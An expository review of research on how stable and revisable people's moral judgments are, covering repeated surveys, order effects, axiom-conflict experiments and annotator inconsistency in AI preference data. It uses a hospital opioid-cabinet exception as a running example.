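Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a case with probability p each time, regardless of what they said before. Their answers on two occasions differ if they give the usual answer first and the other one second, or the reverse. Each order has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). A person who gives their usual answer 90% of the time therefore contradicts their earlier answer 18% of the time. If they give it 80% of the time, the figure is 32%, and at 99% it is 2%. If people in a kidney study departed from their usual answers 20% of the time, a hospital should expect a second survey to contradict the first more often than that.

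Stability on the second controversial pair averaged 86.4%, but some people never changed their answer and others split their answers almost evenly between the two options. Given the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, a person's answers on two occasions should differ about 19% of the time. If everyone had been 86.4% stable, the figure would be about 24%.

Asking only a few times also makes people's answers look more stable than they are. If someone answers twice by tossing a coin, the answers will match half the time (a score of 100%) and differ half the time (a score of 50%), for an average of 75%. That average falls to 66% over six showings and 59% over twenty. So if a hospital asked its nurses about Maria twice and found 75% stability, the nurses might all have been guessing.

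### Why answers change

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. On the second controversial pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. A pair's complexity isn't enough to make answers unstable either. The patients in the first uncontroversial pair differed in all five details, as they did in every controversial pair, yet stability was 99%.

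The best predictor was how close the decision was for the person making it. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, using the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum of weight × (A's value − B's value) over all the details.

A total near zero means the person sees the two patients as about equally deserving. On the controversial pairs, people with totals further from zero gave steadier answers (a rank correlation of 0.54). Keswani and colleagues found the same link when they estimated the weights only from pairs that didn't repeat, so it doesn't come from using the same answers to estimate the weights and to measure steadiness.

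A person who thinks two patients are equally deserving can also choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing their view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a survey with two possible answers counts this indifference as instability. A hospital could add "either would be acceptable" to the options for Maria's case, but the engineer would still have to decide what the cabinet does.

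### Comparing whole sessions

The repeated pairs show whether people change their answers, but not whether they change how they decide. To study that, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then had the models predict choices for 10,000 new pairs. They defined model stability as the agreement between two sessions' models beyond what chance would produce:

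model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

Boerstler and colleagues had used the plain percentage of agreement. In their second study, models built from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each same-person model used only one session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. With less data, the single-session models were bound to differ more, even if the person hadn't changed.

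The researchers measured part of that problem by simulating a person who follows a fixed list of priorities without error. Models fitted to different sessions of this simulated person agreed on only 89% of pairs. The researchers took the gap between 89% and 80% as evidence that real people change how they decide. That may be right, but a person with fixed priorities who sometimes wavered on close calls would also score below 89%.

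If people only wavered at random, answers given a week apart would agree as well as answers given two days apart, whereas gradual changes in their weights would make agreement fall as the gap grew. Keswani and colleagues found a small fall (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests some gradual change over two weeks but not much.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures and compared the 153 who were unstable on both with the 147 who were stable on both. Models trained on a person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this difference is expected, because no model can reliably predict random departures from a person's usual answer. But in three of four tests, prediction errors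 for the unstable group also became more frequent as the sessions went on. Random departures at a constant rate can't explain that increase, although growing carelessness could.

### Dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which someone can save several people by causing one person's death. The 7-point scale ran from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The same people rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed.

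On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. The figure ranged from 8% in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs to 20% in the case of a visitor who could divert poisonous gas towards one worker instead of five. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Of the participants, 46% did not cross the midpoint on any dilemma. By the formula for two askings, a 14% chance of disagreement means that a person gives their usual answer about 92% of the time, so these verdicts look somewhat steadier than those on the controversial kidney pairs.

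Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round to test whether people had changed their verdicts because they thought of a good reason. If they had, the new verdicts should usually last. Among the 241 people who gave usable answers, those who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals. The researchers acknowledge that people's memory of their own reasons is unreliable, but both results suggest that most of the changes were not reasoned revisions.

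General moral statements don't seem to be any steadier than verdicts on particular cases. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that verdicts on dilemmas and answers to two moral questionnaires were similarly stable on three measures. So if respondents waver about Maria, the hospital can't assume that their agreement with "never release a dose without confirmation" is any firmer.

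### The influence of the previous case

The kidney researchers shuffled their pairs, but an ordinary survey may show everyone the cases in the same order. If an earlier case influences the answer to a later one, it will do so again when the survey is repeated.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 people, three of which tested the effect of order. In the first, participants played a judge deciding whether a patient who wanted to die and donate his organs could lawfully end his life on hospital premises. When the patient had multiple sclerosis and his case came first, 61 of 98 people granted the request. When his case followed an otherwise identical one about a patient with long-term depression, 39 of 101 did, so the majority verdict on him changed with the order. The verdict on the patient with depression was much the same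 in either order.

The other two studies concerned starving sailors who killed and ate a crewmate. In one version, the captain and mate secretly agreed to kill the apprentice. In the third study, 72 of 102 people convicted them after reading only that version, compared with 90 of 98 who had first judged a crew that chose its victim fairly. In both studies, people's second verdict moved away from their first. If they had only wanted to appear consistent, it would have moved toward the first.

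One explanation for the order effect is that the fair crew made people realise that the captain could have drawn lots, in which case the later verdict would be better informed. Troop and Lagnado tested this by having a prosecutor mention drawing lots, without showing people the other crew. The conviction rate hardly changed (75 of 100). In another study, the prosecutor described a real shipwreck whose survivors had drawn lots. Far more people then mentioned a fairer way of choosing when asked what the sailors could have done. But the conviction rate was 68% with the story and 63% without it, a difference well within chance. Troop and Lagnado suggest that using information to make a decision may affect people more than reading it. A respondent who has just judged a case of an unchecked overdose may therefore treat Maria's case at the opioid cabinet differently from one who has only read the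 ward's overdose figures.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to push a man in front of it, and the other was to flip a switch that would send it towards one person on a side track. Across both groups, 24% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when the switch came first, and 45% did when it came second.

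Philosophers were about as susceptible to the effect of order as the other participants. Instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but didn't detectably reduce the effect. Expertise on these problems didn't detectably reduce it either, nor did having a stable opinion about them before the study, which 40% of the philosophers reported. The subgroups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the effect was at least as large among ethics specialists as among other philosophers. Of the specialists, 26% rated the actions equally in one order and 56% did in the other. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that philosophers are affected. A hospital therefore can't skip repeating its questions because nurses say they have already made up their minds.

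These experiments showed different orders to different people. The gap between 24% and 45% means that at least roughly a fifth of people would have answered differently in the other order, and the share could be higher if some would have switched in the opposite direction. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argue that research on how wording affects moral judgments can't accurately estimate the extent of the effect by comparing different people.

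Order might affect rules too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the order of earlier cases also changed how many philosophers endorsed general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Support was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In the later study it was 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

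### What repetition cannot show

A person can repeat a biased answer indefinitely, like the student who kept choosing one bet while putting a higher price on the other. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found similar reversals in moral judgments across six studies with 719 people. The ranking of two actions could reverse depending on how the researchers asked about them and whether people judged them separately or together. The hospital would notice such a reversal only if it changed how it asked the question between sessions, for example by asking for a choice in one and a rating in the next.

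A low score, however, can come from learning. Suppose a nurse answers "release" in five sessions, reads the ward's incident reports, and answers "wait" in the next five. Her response stability is 50%, the lowest possible. A nurse who alternates between the two answers gets the same score. Counting changes between consecutive answers distinguishes the two nurses, because the first changes once in nine opportunities and the second changes every time.

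Even a lasting change may not be an improvement. Keswani and colleagues found that participants who gave steady answers to the repeated pairs relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired and ignored some details. The team concludes that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

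The majority in a survey can also stay the same while individual respondents change their answers. A large survey would give the same 53% total each time if 53% of respondents always chose one patient and the rest always chose the other, or if every respondent chose the first patient with a probability of 53%. The second controversial kidney pair fell between these extremes, with 53% of answers for one patient and average stability of 86%.

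Random wavering often cancels out in a large group, but not if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 45% of respondents always say "release" about Maria's dose, while the other 55% usually say "wait" but say "release" one time in five. Every large survey would then show about 56% in favor of the exception (45% + 0.2 × 55%), even though most people's usual answer is to wait. To detect this, the hospital would have to question the same people several times and count each person's usual answer.

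### From choosing a patient to making an exception

None of these studies repeated a case in which the verdict conflicts with a rule the respondent has endorsed. In the kidney studies, one patient had to receive the organ, and neither choice broke a rule. A rule could make answers about Maria steadier, because anyone who thinks that nurses must never bypass the second check will say "wait" every time. It could also make them less steady, because people who want to help her would have a strong reason not to. The dilemmas are closer to Maria's case in form, since people choose between acting and leaving things as they are, but the act is killing someone rather than opening a drawer.

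Most participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues expect that the judgments of doctors or kidney patients might be more or less stable. Ward nurses may well give more stable judgments about opioids because they see what happens after a dose, but the results for philosophers are a reason to measure this rather than assume it.

The finding most likely to carry over is that people waver when a decision is close for them. An exception usually needs a cutoff, such as how far away the second nurse must be. Nearly everyone may consistently say "wait" when she is one minute away and "release" when she is three hours away. Each respondent has a point in between where the two options seem equally good, and a single answer there is close to random. Boerstler and colleagues describe the same difficulty for AI systems trained on people's choices, since the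 hard cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line but get the least stable answers. A survey that asks once could therefore give the hospital fairly good evidence that staff want some exception for very long waits, but much weaker evidence that the cutoff should be fifteen minutes instead of twenty-five.

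## Studies that let people see and revise their inconsistencies

A nurse who answers "release" one week and "wait" the next may never notice that her answers conflict. Some researchers show people their conflicting answers, or make the conflict easy to see, and let them change their minds. Respondents should be fairly willing to drop a verdict on Maria that came from the vignette's wording, but if the verdict expresses something they believe, they should keep it and change the rule.

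### Pairs of equivalent cases

Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi presented *Fallible but improvable* at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In their largest experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases on a 6-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, so a consistent person would rate them the same.

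Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, as before. Another saw both cases of each pair on one screen. The last group also saw them together, but first reviewed their original answers and said whether those were consistent.

In the first round, 62% of pairs received two different ratings. The researchers added up the differences across each person's five pairs to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25.

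| Second round | Average score, before and after | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Inconsistent pairs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 → 3.68 | 23% | 38% | 37% |
| Same screen | 5.10 → 2.98 | 38% | 52% | 25% |
| Same screen after the prompt | 5.26 → 2.82 | 48% | 51% | 29% |
| Everyone | 5.16 → 3.16 | 36% | 46% | 30% |

Showing the cases together reduced inconsistency significantly more than repeating them separately. The further difference between 38% and 48% was not significant, and the rest of the table gives little sign that the prompt helped. People fully resolved about the same share of pairs with and without the prompt, and the groups' average scores fell by similar amounts, 46% with it and 42% without it.

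The 62% figure sounds worse than it is, because a difference of a single point counted as inconsistent. The average inconsistent pair differed by about 1.7 points out of a possible 5. Some of that difference is probably the ordinary variation that appears whenever people rate the same dilemma twice. But if that variation were constant, it would have produced as much inconsistency in the second round as in the first, so it can't explain why inconsistency fell.

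Scores fell even for people who never saw a pair side by side. By the second round they had read all the cases and could compare them from memory.

People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some recognised one and kept it, and others removed one without acknowledging it. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people in the UK. Participants recognised inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see this as a reason to ask others to scrutinise our moral views.

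### Endorsed rules and the choices that break them

The conflict over the opioid cabinet is between a rule and a case, not between two cases. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, calls decisions that depart from established principles "case-principle inconsistency". In a representative UK sample of 389 people, 44% did not always put the more severely ill group first when two groups were the same size, although the usual principles of health policy require it. These people may disagree with those principles, so a researcher would have to find out which rules they accept to show that they contradict themselves.

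In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, see and revise their inconsistencies. The rules were six axioms of choice, general principles that economists use to define rational decisions. Participants could either have an axiom determine their choice between lotteries or make the choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who had picked A over B and B over C would get A over C. The lotteries could pay up to $30. Participants did not know which lotteries an axiom would be applied to, so they had to judge it as a general rule.

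Participants then made 33 choices between specific lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people often break the axioms when choosing between them. Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had endorsed. Participants could drop the axiom, change their choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Axiom, in plain words | Endorsed it | Left the conflict | Dropped the axiom | Changed their choices to fit |
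|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| If you pick A over B, do so when each is mixed with the same third lottery | 83% | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| If two mixtures share a part, swapping that part in both changes nothing | 82% | 41% | 0% | 55% |
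| If you pick A over B once, do so every time | 85% | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| All 468 conflicts | | 37% | 13% | 47% |

In the remaining 3% of conflicts, people changed something without resolving the conflict in either of these ways. When they resolved a conflict by changing only the axiom or only their choices, they kept the axiom about four times in five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. Endorsing an axiom had not helped people follow it. Those who endorsed one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

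People may leave a conflict unresolved without being convinced of both sides. Nobody has an obvious reason to want a lottery with a worse chance of beating any given amount, and 90% of participants endorsed the axiom against choosing one. Yet they left 49% of their conflicts with that axiom in place, probably because they didn't see why their choices broke it or didn't want to spend time on it. In another version of the experiment, where keeping an axiom switched off cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last, which looks like fatigue. So if a respondent keeps both "never release a dose without confirmation" and "release Maria's dose", a hospital shouldn't assume that the respondent has thought it through.

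Some of the 37% may have held a coherent view, because the experiment did not let anyone keep an axiom and add an exception to it. A participant who accepted the axiom in general but not in this case could only drop the axiom, change the choice or leave the two in conflict. A hospital that copied this design would need to let people rewrite the rule.

### When the exception has an argument behind it

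An older experiment had a very different result. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) used a problem of the kind devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which is easiest to follow with 100 numbered lottery tickets, one of which wins:

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 100 million francs | 100 million | 100 million |
| First choice, risky option | 500 million | nothing | 100 million |
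| Second choice, safer option | 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | 500 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that this is a mistake. Within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so under his sure-thing principle those tickets can't be a reason to prefer either option. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets. Allais replied that a prudent person can reasonably value certainty, which only the first choice offers. Savage himself had broken the principle when Allais put the problem to him in 1952, but he later changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

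Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people such a problem, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and asked again. Breaking the principle remained the most common response.

The sample was small and the money imaginary, but a replication at the University of Osnabrück with 147 people and real payments had the same overall result. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after reading an argument, though many people switched. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's. Half of the 32 had started with the risky option in the first choice and the safer one in the second, a combination that neither man's argument supports.

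This suggests that a rule is likely to survive when nobody defends the choices that break it, because people give up such choices fairly readily. When each side has a respectable argument, some people move each way. Maria's case is more like Allais's problem than a slip, because severe pain is a reason to open the cabinet. A hospital therefore can't use the four-in-five figure to predict how often its staff would side with the two-nurse rule.

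Nielsen and Rehbeck explained axioms in general terms and confronted people with the ones they had endorsed, while Slovic and Tversky presented arguments about a particular problem. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that both approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". The answers people give afterwards depend partly on what the researcher chose to teach.

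### Cases that change the general belief

A single counterexample can also lead people to revise a general moral belief, as Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel reported in 2015. If Maria's vignette reveals a real exception, it should similarly lead the respondent to revise their view of the cabinet rule.

But the revision can go too far. Someone who abandons the two-nurse rule altogether because of Maria also removes the check on ordinary nights, when the second nurse is two minutes away, and her case gives no reason to do that. Researchers who only ask whether support for "never" has fallen can't distinguish this person from someone who now wants a narrow exception.

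Experience with outcomes can also have a broad effect. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2024), in *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making*, found that what people learned from the consequences of earlier choices carried over to a questionnaire about general moral views. They describe this as genuine moral learning. Whether such learning improves a view depends on which consequences people see. Hospital staff who saw only the nights when an unchecked dose turned out to be harmless would learn to trust unchecked doses.

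Interviews can record what lesson respondents draw from a case. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients matter, then chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. Four changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview. Six were unsure of some judgments, and participants noted that more information about the patients might change their decision.

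With so few people, the share who would change an opinion in such an interview could be from about 6% to 44%. The participants' explanations are more useful than the count because they include the kind of detail an exception needs. Ten participants did not treat every extra unit of a factor as equally important, and some applied a threshold. For example, a nurse might explain that the second nurse's distance matters only once the wait is longer than the patient can safely bear, which could not be learned from a tick next to "release".

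An interviewer who asks "why?" may prompt a reason that played no part in the choice, but Keswani and colleagues could at least hear when a participant abandoned a principle, narrowed it or became unsure.

### Whether revised answers are better

Making two answers agree improves their expected accuracy only if the respondent is more likely to settle on the right answer than the wrong one. Suppose two cases are equivalent and have the same right verdict. A respondent who says "release" to one and "wait" to the other has one answer wrong. If the respondent then makes the answers match, choosing the right verdict with probability q, both are wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of wrong answers is 2(1 − q). This is less than one only if q is above one half. The respondent gets 0.6 answers wrong on average if q is 0.7, but 1.4 if q is 0.3, because the respondent then usually gives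 up the right answer.

The scores in *Fallible but improvable* can't show which of these happened. Suppose someone rates releasing Maria's dose at 5 and releasing an identical unnamed patient's dose at 2. Revising the ratings to two 5s, two 2s or two 3s would reduce the inconsistency score by the same amount.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment offers some evidence about q, because it included a reversed version of each axiom that nobody should want, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, pick C over A". Only about 11% of participants endorsed the average reversed axiom. The researchers showed some participants an axiom and its reverse together because they had endorsed both. When these people dropped just one, they dropped the reversed one more than 89% of the time. People can evidently pick out the sounder rule when the difference is this stark.

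The reversed axioms also show how much people yield to a rule simply because it is presented to them. When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and a reversed axiom, they changed their choices to fit the senseless rule 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the real axioms. The merits of the rule therefore mattered a great deal, but some people still followed a bad one.

In an online version with 500 people, the difference disappeared. That experiment tested only the axiom about mixing in a third lottery, probably the hardest of the six to understand. Among people who resolved a conflict with the axiom, about 56% changed their choices to fit it, compared with about 58% for its reverse. People who endorsed the reversed version tended to do worse on comprehension questions about the task, so they aren't typical. But a hospital that surveys the public online should expect some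 respondents like them, and greater consistency among them would be poor evidence of reflection.

Under what psychologists call the understanding/acceptance principle, it counts in a norm's favour if people accept it more as they understand it better. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, saw little evidence that this could help decide between competing norms. The online results are also mixed. People who understood the task better were more likely to endorse the axiom at the start. But after a conflict, people who scored above average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about as likely to drop the axiom (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Lower scorers changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom.

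Participants may also revise because they think the researcher wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral wording and letting people change either side or neither. However, the screen showed how the choices broke the rule and which choices would have followed it, but gave no reason for keeping the original choices. This may have biased people towards the rule, and the 36% for senseless rules is consistent with that.

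For moral cases, asking people outright whether their answers were consistent resolved no more pairs than showing the cases together. This is the best evidence that participants were not mainly trying to please the researcher. If they were, the question should have resolved many more pairs, because it makes the researcher's interest obvious. Still, putting two similar cases on one screen may already have been enough of a hint.

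Comparing cases can also change which considerations people give the most weight. Landy and colleagues asked people to judge killing one person directly to save many, and killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who saw one action at a time rated the direct killing as worse, but the ranking reversed when they saw both. The evaluability hypothesis would explain this, since the number of lives saved is easier to weigh when people can compare it with another number. The reversal alone doesn't show whether attention to the numbers improved people's judgments or made them neglect a sound objection to killing someone directly.

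### Recording the direction of change

| Design | What people can change | What it records about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating pairs of equivalent cases | Either verdict | The inconsistency score records only the size of the gap |
| Showing endorsed axioms beside choices | The axiom, the choices, both or neither | Which side gave way in each conflict |
| Presenting an argument and asking again | The choices | Whether people moved towards the principle or away from it, but not whether they accept it as a general rule |
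| Interviews | Anything they have said | Which view changed and the reason given, though for few people |

Only the design in which people endorsed axioms shows how often they revised the general rule and how often they revised the particular choice. Caviola and colleagues compared a single decision with a matching policy, which showed only which average changed.

Even a complete record of revisions needs a comparison group. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not let people revise choices that already fitted an axiom, because more screens would have tired them, so nobody knows how many of those choices people would have changed anyway. The hospital could show every respondent both of their answers, even when the answers agree. If 20% of people with matching answers change their verdict on Maria when given the chance, a 25% rate among people with conflicting answers is little evidence that the conflict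 led them to revise.

The hospital could also vary the argument people read before they revise, as well as the patient it names. If only people who read about pain keep the exception for Maria, the hospital has learned more about the argument's effect than about its respondents' considered judgment.

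## Evidence from AI systems built on people's judgments

AI developers already train systems on large numbers of case verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators rate a model's responses or pick the better of two. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce responses that the second predicts annotators will favor. Nobody writes down a rule at any stage, so an annotator's reaction to a turn of phrase can shape the finished system without anyone having considered it as an exception.

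Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four types.

| Type of answer | What it means | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator builds an answer from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret the answer with caution |
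| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The answer expresses the annotator's values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled | Train on it |

They also propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare answers to different items that involve the same value. None of these tests would reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because both annotators can be consistent.

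The team applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses from AI models. They found 44 cases where an annotator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the team called a non-attitude. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team called this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They classified the 44 cases as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

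The researchers assigned these labels from their own reading of each conversation, not from anything the annotators said about their scores. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they labeled every unstable score for a greeting a non-attitude. They looked only at unstable scores, so the counts don't show how common each type is among annotators' answers in general.

To study the effect of rewording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. On three pairs of requests that the team considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating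 boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

The two wordings in that pair may not be equivalent, though. The average rating was 79.6 for the first and 64.7 for the second, perhaps because "ignoring alarms" sounds like sabotage and "maximise power" sounds like engineering. An annotator might accept that as a reason for the difference, in which case the difference isn't a presentation artifact. A pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability. In that pair, 22% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed the instability.

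### When an exception looks like inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues' headline result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. It relies on a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, and each theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts, the team calculated:

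inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that person's ratings of the same size.

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing preferences, because the ratings vary as much within the theme as they do overall. But the prompts in a theme are different requests, so a high ratio doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

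Suppose Ana and Ben each rate six prompts about drugs and six about gardening, and both give every gardening prompt 10. Ana gives all six drug prompts 90. Ben gives 90 to the three that ask how to make drugs and 10 to the three that ask how to recognise an overdose. Ana's ratio for the drug theme is 0 and Ben's is about 1.5. Ben's is higher because he made an exception for overdose questions, and it would be higher even if both gave exactly the same ratings next week.

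Ben's average rating is also lower than Ana's (30 versus 50). Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Some of the pattern could instead come from people like Ben, who see exceptions within a theme and so rate fewer prompts as harmful.

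The 13-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To study majority labels, the team repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Labels change whichever half is dropped, probably because some prompts are close to the cutoff. Dropping a random half would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

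So removal could well exclude real views, though probably not any obvious social group, since age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. For example, a nurse might say that the opioid cabinet should usually wait for a second nurse but release doses that a pharmacist has already sealed. Her answers vary within the opioid theme, so the filter might drop her and keep a colleague who says "wait" every time. The remaining data would then understate the nurses' support for the exception.

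Even someone who gives conflicting answers to the same case may mean both. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that preferences come in layers, from immediate wants to long-term commitments and abstract values, and that these layers can conflict. It would be safer to repeat the exact item and ask anyone who changes their answer why. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve the trained model.

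### Principles from people's reasons

Some developers train models on a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI produces one from existing comparisons by having a language model propose principles that could explain people's choices.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how such a guess can go wrong. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the AI says it doesn't speak that language and asks for English. In the other, it says it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks what they mean. An annotator preferred the second response, which is also longer and more detailed, so a model might infer that people want detail. But the annotator's written reason was that the request for English seemed snarky and dismissive.

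In Bell and colleagues' method, a language model rewrites such reasons as general principles, groups similar ones and summarises each group. The method keeps the principles that best predict people's choices, then adds others based on people's general statements about how AI should behave.

In a survey, 51 people compared a ten-principle constitution made this way with one that a model had inferred from comparisons alone. For personal use, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the other. On moral grounding, 43 rated the new one higher and 2 rated it lower. However, half of the new constitution's principles came from the general statements, and all 70 written explanations that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred it. The survey therefore can't show that asking for reasons caused these results.

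Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, and the scores for the two constitutions were very similar. The clearest difference was in fairness, where the guessed principles scored slightly higher. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. The difference between separate and joint evaluation may be a simpler explanation. Few people would object to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own, but when they see the list it belongs to next to one that mentions harm and bias, they can easily notice that the first list mentions neither.

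The study also shows that people raise different concerns when they discuss cases than when they discuss AI in general. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons for particular choices and 11.5% of the general statements, and words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%. The reasons and the statements came from different datasets, so the people differed as well as the questions. Bell and colleagues' explanation is that annotators have little reason to mention safety because models already behave acceptably in most conversations. A hospital that based its cabinet rules on ordinary nights would have a similar problem, because staff rarely need to explain the danger of an overdose.

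Exceptions can be lost even when people are asked for their reasons. Bell and colleagues told the language model to leave contextual details out of its summaries, and none of the ten final principles contains an "unless". Omitting those details may suit principles about a chatbot's general manner, but an exception for the cabinet would consist of such details.

### Principles rewritten to fit the cases

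*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that often added exceptions to principles. A language model proposed principles from comparisons, and the researchers checked each one against up to 100 comparisons. In most runs, they discarded a principle if it agreed with less than 55% of the choices it applied to. If it agreed with 55% to 65%, they showed the model some cases the principle had got right and some it had got wrong, and asked for a better version.

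One of the resulting principles is to prefer responses with concrete details about features, with the plausible exception of when the user asks for something brief or simple. Another is to prefer accurate, practical instructions unless correctness is the main concern, and in that case to prefer accuracy. This second exception changes nothing, because the principle already favors accurate instructions.

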